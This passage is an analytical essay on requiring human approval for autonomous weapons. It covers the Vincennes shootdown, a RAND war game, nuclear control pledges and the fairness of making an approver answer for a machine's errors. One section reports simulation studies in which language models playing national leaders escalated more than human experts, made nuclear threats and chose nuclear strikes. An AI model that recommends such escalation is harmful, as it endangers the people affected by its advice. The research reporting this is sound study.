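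Then people on the *Vincennes* began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. Aegis correctly recorded it climbing past 12,000 feet and displayed the numbers to the crew. Someone had suggested it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers had acknowledged the remark. The investigators blamed "scenario fulfilment", meaning that people under stress had fitted what they saw to the attack they had trained for.

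Petrov and the crew of the *Vincennes* both interpreted uncertain data according to what they expected. Petrov doubted his computers because he expected a real attack to look different. The crew expected an attack from Bandar Abbas so strongly that they assumed every aircraft leaving it was hostile, and they overlooked correct computer data. A human decision can therefore speed up a crisis as well as slow it down. An autonomous Aegis system would not have mistaken the aircraft's climb for a dive, though it might still have fired because a sailor had labelled the aircraft an enemy fighter.

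Nobody on the *Vincennes* faced discipline. The Navy gave Rogers the Legion of Merit in 1990 for his service as commanding officer. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting liability.

The Navy had been harder on a captain who held fire. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Navy reprimanded the ship's captain, Glenn Brindel, for failing to defend it, and he retired early. It also changed the rules of engagement in the Gulf so that ships could fire at threatening aircraft before being attacked. Rogers would have known this when he had a few minutes to decide whether to fire on an unidentified aircraft. If armed forces punish hesitation more than mistaken attacks, approvers have a personal reason to fire. The scapegoating objection usually concerns blame for strikes that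 approvers authorise, but fear of being blamed for refusing a strike may be more likely to start a war.

The shootdown did not start a wider war. Iran accepted a UN ceasefire resolution with Iraq about two weeks later, and some historians think the shootdown contributed because Iranian leaders took it as a sign that the United States was entering the war against them. If so, they were responding to a message that nobody in Washington had meant to send. Washington called the shootdown an honest error, while Iran's government maintains that it was reckless. The American explanation was harder to believe because a captain had given the order and could not blame a malfunction.

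### RAND's war game

RAND, an American research institute, studied escalation between autonomous weapons more directly in its exploratory report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The report describes a war game set in a future where China is the strongest power in East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it. All four countries have AI and autonomous weapons. According to Yuna Wong, the lead author, in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the researchers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

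An article by Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the moves. After China declared that it would impose its will on the region, the United States launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the AI system that advised it. Japan and the United States then held exercises with their ships' missile defences set to fire without approval, and China only watched. China followed its AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not understand the purpose of this move, and the blockade failed.

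China next tried to stop Japanese ships from leaving port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent uncrewed submarine-hunting aircraft, China shot them down. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine. Wong said that these first human deaths "really raised the temperature". China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, causing casualties, and the fleets withdrew. When the game ended, the American side was considering an attack on China's aircraft carriers.

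RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. It also thought that escalation was less likely when people made the decisions and machines did most of the fighting, as was mostly the case on the American and Japanese side. China left more decisions to AI while still putting people in danger. Because the two sides differed in both respects, the game cannot show how much of the escalation risk came from machines making decisions and how much from putting crews in danger.

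The moves also fit the conclusion less well than the summary suggests. The first deaths came when the side that relied more on human decisions chose to sink a crewed submarine. The AI's strangest move, the one-ship blockade, caused confusion but no deaths. And China did not react when the allies set their missile defences to work automatically. The blockade is probably the game's best evidence in favour of human decisions, because a person could at least have explained its purpose to the other side.

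This was a single game about weapons that did not yet exist on such a scale, and the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's article points out that different players might have produced a different result. War games are useful for finding possibilities that planners have overlooked, but one game is not enough to estimate how likely any of them is. To test the effect of requiring approval, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times, with and without an approval rule, keeping everything else the same.

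### Language models as leaders

Researchers have since run many more simulations by having language models play the leaders. In a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, models played eight countries over 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that all the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. But the study had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better.

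Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine*. They divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams and gave them a war game about a crisis between American warships and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Each team first advised the president on whether and how to use a new AI weapon. In the second round, the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it had misfired, killing some of the Chinese militia. The teams then planned what to do next. Three OpenAI models played the same game by simulating teams of experts.

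The experts and the models often made similar choices, but the models tended to be more aggressive. The difference was clearest among teams that had first tried to calm things down.

| Players | Chance of aggressive action after an aggressive first round | Chance after a de-escalatory first round |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

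The experts look more restrained than the models, though the difference from GPT-4 is well within the margin of error. Even so, about two-thirds of the human teams that started cautiously turned aggressive after the accident. The experts' choices did not differ significantly depending on whether Lamparth and colleagues had told them the AI weapon was accurate or inaccurate. This suggests that people in a crisis may not adjust their trust in a weapon to its record.

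The models also simulated people poorly. The discussions they generated were polite, with hardly any disagreement, and describing every team member as a pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath" did not significantly change the models' decisions.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six newer models with American MBA students in four simulations, three of them about international crises. The models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions and 16% to 33% of second-round decisions. Both groups moved to more severe actions in the second round. The students were not officials facing a real war, so their choices are weak evidence of how leaders would behave.

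*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most dramatic results, from a tournament of 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

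Payne also included accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and only that player knew. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose a large but limited nuclear attack, and an accident turned it into all-out nuclear war. An opponent that sees only the attack cannot know whether anyone intended it. Human approval could prevent some of these accidents, but it could not prove to the opponent that a particular attack was accidental.

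GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadlines limited the number of turns left in the game but did not reduce the time for thinking about each decision. The games with deadlines also had different stories. For both reasons, the results do not show that haste causes escalation.

The models also behave inconsistently. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on several versions of each of 76 escalation scenarios, running every prompt five times. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts, so a single alarming answer is weak evidence of what the same model would recommend next time.

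These studies are a good reason not to let a language model decide whether to go to war, but they provide much less evidence about weapons that fire without approval. The models played presidents, weighing their country's reputation and choosing between options such as a summit and a nuclear strike, whereas a ship's missile defence compares radar tracks with stored rules. A mandatory approval rule concerns the person at the console or the commander above them. None of the studies tested the effect of such a rule by comparing a model acting alone with one whose proposals a person could reject.

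### When delay is dangerous

The military objection to requiring human approval is that the slower side may lose. In RAND's game, the American and Japanese approach was less escalatory but left China to decide when the conflict would intensify. Losing the initiative can be worth it in a crisis that neither side wants to become a war, but it is harder to accept once war has started. An army that expects the approval requirement to make it lose will probably abandon the requirement when it matters most.

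Missile defence often leaves no time for a useful pause. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and a system that protects a tank from rockets has far less. The human decision has to come earlier, when a commander chooses whether to switch on the automatic mode and for how long.

An exception for such weapons would not greatly weaken the argument about escalation, because destroying an incoming missile is much less provocative than attacking the ship that launched it. The serious danger is that the incoming object is an airliner, and the *Vincennes* case shows that a few minutes of human judgement do not reliably prevent a crew from shooting one down. Adding an approver might help less than restricting automatic fire to targets that move in ways no airliner can.

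The escalation argument for human approval is strongest for attacks on an enemy's territory, ships or command posts. These attacks usually leave more time and are more likely to provoke retaliation, so a delay is less risky and could prevent more harm.

Another objection is that rivals may drop approval first. CNAS warns that competition could push states to hand control to machines even when they know the risks. But a state that requires approval can slow an exchange of fire even if its rival does not. In the example of the two navies, suppose one side's weapons return fire in two seconds and the other side takes a minute to approve each reply. The two sides would fire eight replies in five minutes, which is much closer to the five if both required approval than to the 150 if neither did. This works only if the automated side fires solely in reply to attacks. If it keeps firing on its own,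 the side that waits absorbs the damage.

States may also have a reason to give up control. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a country can make a threat more believable by making it harder for itself to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether automation has this effect. They asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening NATO with nuclear weapons. Either a person or an automated system would carry out the threat, depending on the version. All three groups gave at least some evidence that the automated threat was more believable or more effective, but the results were inconsistent.

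Members of the public, but not the politicians, also thought the automated threat more likely to lead to an accident. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, and people's answers about an imaginary crisis may not match what they would do in a real one. Still, the incentive is troubling because the threat works by removing human control. In RAND's game, too, players changed how autonomous their weapons were to show resolve. A promise to keep human approval is therefore most likely to fail in a crisis, when each side wants to look determined.

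### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have come closest to agreeing to keep a human decision in the use of nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. The statement is not a treaty, set up no inspections, and does not legally bind their successors. In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues still counted the United States and China among seven nuclear-armed states that have said in some form that humans will stay in control. The other five are Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. North Korea and Israel are the only nuclear-armed states not included.

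These promises are easy to make, because few leaders want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war. They are also hard to verify, since launch procedures are secret. A country whose submarines can survive a first strike gives up little military capability by making them, because it does not need to respond within seconds. Even an unverified promise could give officials a reason to object if someone proposed automating a launch.

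The promises do not specify what the person deciding must know. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand, which could use sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker. A human would still have made the final decision, but might have known almost nothing except what the system had reported.

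Software can also influence the decision long before anyone makes it. The political scientist James Johnson argues that even tools that only advise leaders will be destabilising if they replace human critical thinking and empathy. His claim is too broad, because software that caught false alarms could give leaders more time. After Petrov's false alarm, Soviet engineers reduced the risk of another by checking the data against a satellite in a different orbit.

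But a promise that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons does not guarantee that a human will assess the warnings, as Petrov did. A government could let software judge every warning and send it straight to the leadership, and still keep that promise.

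## Whether it is fair to ask one person to answer for a machine's errors

Petrov's superiors questioned him intensely and reprimanded him over a logbook, although he was right about the alarm. An approver who turns out to be wrong has more to fear. Armed forces seem to punish approvers less often than critics expect, but an arrangement can be unfair even if it rarely hurts anyone. Even if human approval prevents some wrongful deaths, a state that requires it still has to decide what it may fairly ask of an approver who missed the software's error.

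### The moral gambit

In 2022 the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed an answer for autonomous weapons, whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. People are normally responsible for an outcome if they intended it, caused it, understood what might follow and could have chosen differently. Suppose an officer sends an autonomous vehicle to disable enemy generators, and it wrecks a town's water pump. The officer neither intended this nor could have foreseen it, so it is hard to say she is responsible.

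Under Taddeo and Blanchard's solution, a person who knows that the weapon may behave unexpectedly agrees before the mission to answer for whatever it does, and hopes that nothing goes wrong. They call this a moral gambit. It must be voluntary, so an army may not order anyone to take it or treat it as part of a job. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had earlier proposed that people of high enough rank would accept responsibility for such weapons by taking office. Taddeo and Blanchard reject this because they think these people would often be responsible only in name and could become scapegoats.

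They also recommend eight safeguards. Armed forces should buy systems whose reasoning people can follow, and study how predictable each weapon is. The people who decide whether to use a weapon should know the technology and the place where it will operate, and should have records of how developers built it. Every use should have a justification that weighs the risks against the benefits. Armed forces should also reduce the risk of deaths (for example, with a remote off switch), set up a procedure for finding and redressing mistakes, and audit the whole process.

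Even with these safeguards, Taddeo and Blanchard would forbid the gambit for weapons intended to kill people, because the person taking it would be gambling with other people's lives. They think that even enemy soldiers, who are not immune from attack as civilians are, can at least expect that if they are killed, it will be because someone meant to kill them and not because someone lost a bet. The claim about soldiers is open to Heller's objection that bombs and shells have always killed soldiers whom nobody had in mind.

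Taddeo and Blanchard define a lethal weapon by its purpose, so one meant only to destroy equipment is non-lethal even if it kills someone. The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia is an awkward case for this definition. Its operators had sent it to destroy propane tanks, so it was non-lethal by purpose and they could in theory have taken the gambit. But Taddeo and Blanchard also require armed forces to reduce the risk of deaths to the lowest possible level, and sending explosives to a petrol station in a city hardly meets that requirement. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett 2026) adds that treating all fuel canisters as targets was probably a war crime. The operators would be responsible for that choice even without the gambit, because they made it deliberately.

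Unlike these operators, an approver sees a proposed target before anything happens. If she can examine the truck beside the farmhouse and judge for herself, she is making an ordinary military decision under uncertainty. If she has only the label and the confidence score, she is betting the lives of the people in the truck on the software being right. By Taddeo and Blanchard's reasoning, no army should let her make that bet, even if she volunteers, so their proposal does not justify nominal approval.

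### How armies might respond

Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, imagines an officer, Jay, who takes the gambit of accepting responsibility for an autonomous weapon, which then makes an error. For that responsibility to mean anything, Jay should face some consequence, such as a legal penalty or damage to his career. Chomanski doubts that he would. In the American military, commanders decide whether to send a case to trial, deal with it administratively or drop it, and an investigation might embarrass them too. Soldiers have little reason to report each other. Outside pressure is also weak. By one count, only ten reporters covered the Pentagon full-time in 2010, while the Pentagon employed thousands of people to manage public opinion. His main example is the 2021 Kabul drone strike, after which some commentators praised the Pentagon just for investigating and admitting a mistake. If officers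 expect leniency, they will probably use autonomous weapons too readily, whatever an ethics audit recommends.

Kabul suits this argument better than Kunduz, where the same military penalised 16 people, although commanders chose the penalties there too. Most of his evidence is American, and other armies may behave differently. Even if armies are usually lenient, approvers are still at risk, because an army under political pressure may want one person to punish. A junior officer who has signed a statement accepting responsibility for the machine would be a convenient choice.

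Chomanski argues that the gambit could also make officers too cautious. He compares them to the American drug regulator, the FDA, which critics say is too cautious because people blame it for deaths from a bad drug but not for deaths from a delay. In the early 1980s, an FDA team was ready to recommend a genetically engineered insulin after four months, when such reviews took more than two and a half years on average. The team leader's supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective, but refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. An officer who must answer for an autonomous weapon might similarly leave it unused when it could save lives.

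His military example is the massacre at Srebrenica in 1995, when Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys while UN peacekeepers stayed in a nearby base. The peacekeepers' mandate allowed lethal force only in self-defence, so he does not claim that fear of blame was the main reason they didn't intervene. Most UN missions are now allowed to use force to protect civilians, but they hardly ever do. The legal scholars Cedric Ryngaert and Nico Schrijver think this is partly because peacekeepers "fear penalties for action rather than for inaction".

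The comparison with medicine works best where delay would kill people, as when missiles are approaching a ship or a militia is about to attack civilians. It works less well for a planned attack on a house, where an overcautious approver might only delay the strike until someone has checked who lives there. Soldiers also do not always fear action more than inaction, since the American Navy reprimanded the captain of the *Stark* for failing to defend his ship. An army could reduce the bias in both directions by reviewing refusals as well as strikes and judging each by what the approver knew at the time. Chomanski does not reject the gambit, but he wants researchers to find out how any such scheme changes the balance between wrongly using weapons and wrongly holding them back.

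### Blame, penalties and explanations

"Taking responsibility" can mean several things. A person deserves blame if she did something wrong and had a fair chance to do otherwise. She is liable to punishment if an institution may penalise her, for example with a reprimand or a prison sentence. She may also have a duty to explain what happened and help repair the damage. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) similarly distinguishes being responsible for an action from being blameworthy or liable for it.

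A person can have a duty to explain a harm without being to blame for it. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child who has darted into the road. Nobody should resent the driver, but most people would think there was something wrong with him if he felt nothing and drove on. He should at least stop and tell the police and the parents what he saw, because he was the one driving.

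An approver who authorises a mistaken strike owes something similar. Elke Schwarz argues in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026) that responsibility originally meant answering to other people, and that asking only whether a weapon is legal leaves this out. In the case of the truck beside the farmhouse, those people would include the family who lived there. Secrecy and safety would usually prevent the approver from speaking to them, but the armed forces could pass on her account. The state would have to pay for the house and the funerals, because a lieutenant couldn't afford to. She would make amends mostly through honest testimony, which might help someone correct the software before it repeats the mistake.

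Suppose the truck turns out to have been a hay baler. What would be fair depends on how the mistake happened.

| What happened | Who deserves blame | Fair penalty | Who must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approver studied the footage, but it was misleading | Perhaps nobody | None | The approver and whoever supplied the footage |
| She had clear footage and enough time, but did not look | The approver | A reprimand, removal from the job or, in a bad case, a trial | The approver |
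| She had a few seconds and no power to slow the queue | Mainly whoever set the pace | A penalty for that officer | Both of them |

An approver who expects punishment has a reason to say as little as possible. An army that wants to know why its software fails should therefore punish only people who were at fault.

*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes a harder case, in which everyone did what they could to foresee failures and the weapon still made an indiscriminate attack. Someone who had taken the gambit would be responsible. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person guilty, just as promising to answer for bad weather doesn't make anyone guilty of it. Taddeo and Blanchard could reply that the person is to blame for knowingly taking a risk. That is a good reply if the risk was unreasonable, but then everyone who took the same risk is equally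 to blame, including officers whose weapons worked as intended.

Two approvers on the same shift may give similar labels the same hurried glance, and one kills a rocket crew while the other kills a farmer. Investigators will probably question only the second, although both were equally careless. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck. A promise made in advance to answer for the machine's errors can give an approver a duty to explain and to help with repair, and perhaps to give up her post if things go badly, but it can't make her more blameworthy than a colleague who did the same thing and was lucky.

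### Ray Ramos's mistake

In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of American Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. He recalls in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) that they were twenty hours into a firefight and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

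He had far more control than an approver who works through a list. He knew the men giving him information and could ask what they had seen. He was on the same mountain and could have told them to wait. He was exhausted and in danger, which reduced his control, but nobody had given him a quota of targets. An approver at a screen usually can't question the software, may not know how often it is wrong, and probably had no part in choosing it. She is safer and perhaps less tired, but this helps only if she has the time and evidence to use her judgement.

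Ramos's conduct is admirable, but it is a better example for people in charge than for a junior approver. By speaking up, he protected the snipers and gunners, who had less authority than he did, from blame. A junior approver who did the same after a software error would often be protecting people with more authority than she had, including the officers who bought the system and decided how quickly she should work.

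Ramos thinks that software that compared sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have prevented his mistake. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but he wants people to keep the decision to use lethal force in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb.

### Consent under orders

If accepting responsibility for a machine's errors has to be voluntary, it fits badly into an organisation that runs on orders. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, reports that some critics think military hierarchies already compromise meaningful consent. They were discussing biological enhancements for soldiers, but a lieutenant whose colonel asks her to answer for a targeting system may find it just as hard to refuse.

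Miller (2025) writes in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* that operators "freely choose" to pull the trigger even when they are following orders, and should not do so if the attack would be unlawful. He also allows that an operator may have less moral responsibility than a commander, and under some arrangements no institutional responsibility. These claims are compatible because some orders are easier to refuse than others. A soldier can recognise that an order to shoot a child is unlawful, but an approver who refuses to approve the two-hundredth name of the day because she feels rushed has no obvious crime to point to, and her superior can give the name to someone else.

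For her consent to mean much, the army would have to tell her the software's error rate and known weaknesses. She would also need to be able to turn down the post without harming her career, and to stop if conditions changed, for example if her workload rose from the ten targets a day she had agreed to review to three hundred. If too few people volunteered, the army would have to order someone to do the job or carry out fewer strikes. Taddeo and Blanchard's condition would rule out ordering someone, so requiring consent would limit the pace of killing. A general might find that limit unacceptable, though an opponent of fast targeting would probably welcome it.

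The approver's consent matters less for the duty to explain her decision. An army can reasonably require every soldier who uses force to give an honest account of it, as it already does. It would need the approver's consent only to make her bear more blame than her conduct deserved, and even her consent might not make that fair.

### The cost to the approver

Approving lethal force can also harm the approver even when nobody accuses them of anything. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) discusses moral injury, the damage to a person's conscience from committing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. It overlaps with post-traumatic stress disorder, but the main feelings are guilt and shame, whereas that disorder is more about fear. In severe cases, moral injury can lead to suicide.

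Alexander, an American naval officer, thinks some researchers are too optimistic in expecting autonomous weapons to spare soldiers this injury by doing the killing. Like Williams's driver, the operator of an autonomous weapon may feel terrible about something they could not control. Soldiers can also become attached to machines. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some bomb-disposal teams named their robots and held something like funerals for them. The ethicist Jai Galliott has suggested that losing control could itself be harmful if a system prevents an operator from making sure that a killing is just, which is close to what happens to a nominal approver.

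No direct evidence about approvers exists yet, so Alexander looks at drone crews. One American study found no significant difference in mental health diagnoses between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft, while a review of other studies reported more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews. Drone crews often watch their targets for hours and guide the weapon themselves, so their experience may differ from that of someone approving a list of targets. In Faas and colleagues' experiment with a delivery drone, participants who had only one available action felt less responsible, so nominal approvers might suffer less. But that experiment involved no deaths, and soldiers may not think hard about what they did until years later.

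The conditions that make approval worthwhile could also make it more painful. An approver who studies close-up video of a man before approving his death will probably find him harder to forget than a name on a list. Filler thinks soldiers should keep some of this burden, because guilt and hesitation restrain violence. He may be right that people who felt nothing would check less carefully, but that is a poor reason to leave one officer with distress that everyone who planned the strike should share. The American Air Force already places mental health staff and chaplains in its drone units, and Alexander suggests building on that support for people who operate autonomous weapons.

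### Sharing responsibility

Miller proposes making responsibility collective. In his example, a soldier sees a man digging and suspects that he is planting a bomb. A drone films the man, analysts examine the video and agree with the soldier, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. They share the aim of killing the man only if he is planting a bomb, and none of them could achieve it alone. Each person is therefore responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the death. If a weapon is unpredictable, the politicians and commanders who knew this and used it anyway share the responsibility, as do designers and manufacturers who knew. Miller thinks this leaves no gap in moral responsibility, although there may still be one in the law.

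After a very bad outcome, he would consider making the whole unit criminally liable, including members who failed to stop or report the others. Commanders would generally face heavier punishment than their subordinates.

This approach would keep the approver but divide her job among an analyst, a commander and an operator. The analyst would have to confirm the software's choice of target with further close-up images and give a judgement independent of the commander. The commander would decide whether to act on it, and the operator would have to refuse an unlawful order. Miller prefers this to letting a weapon fire unless someone stops it, but he would allow the latter in some circumstances, such as a mass air attack that people could not handle themselves. In those cases, the commanders who chose to deploy the weapon would answer for the result.

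Taddeo and Blanchard object to collective responsibility because the many people who design, build and use a weapon may not share any intention. Miller's account does fit a drone crew better than it fits a software company and a distant database office. Punishing a whole unit could also be unjust. The analyst who noticed the school at Minab did the right thing, but worked within the same targeting effort as the commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings. Miller would include only culpable members in the liable group. That is fairer, but investigators would still have to establish who knew what, which is difficult.

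Filler puts more of the burden on institutions and the people who run them. He argues that any accountability gap comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not from the technology. Developers should answer for weaknesses they could have foreseen, operators for how they judge the situation, commanders for authorising the system's use and states for the rules. A detailed log helps investigators reconstruct a strike, but somebody still has to answer for the strike. He also says a commander who cannot explain when a system is reliable "has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it".

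He compares this with naval command. A captain who is asleep when her ship is in a negligent collision can still lose her post, because she was responsible for training the crew and organising the watch. She may bear little or no personal blame for the collision itself, but the penalty can be fair because a captain has great power over how the ship runs. Treating an approver as strictly would be unfair if she had no say over the software, the evidence or the pace of work. The officer who put the system into service is more like the captain.

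Filler's approach would keep an approver only where she has a real decision to make. He thinks people exercise most of their control earlier, through testing and limits on use, and that keeping a human in the loop is meaningless if she only follows a procedure. His claim about institutional choice is too strong when everyone took reasonable care. But even then, someone chose to use a weapon that could still go wrong, and can explain why the risk seemed acceptable.

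The law does not yet provide for either approach. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants new rules that go beyond individual intent, but even command responsibility still depends on a subordinate's crime. A state could go further by requiring a named senior officer to sign for each targeting system before it is used, stating its known error rate, the evidence approvers will see and the minimum time they will have for each decision. The approver would then answer only for how she used that time and evidence. If the truck turned out to be a hay baler, investigators could ask the approver whether she had looked at the footage, and the senior officer why the approver had only ten seconds to do so.
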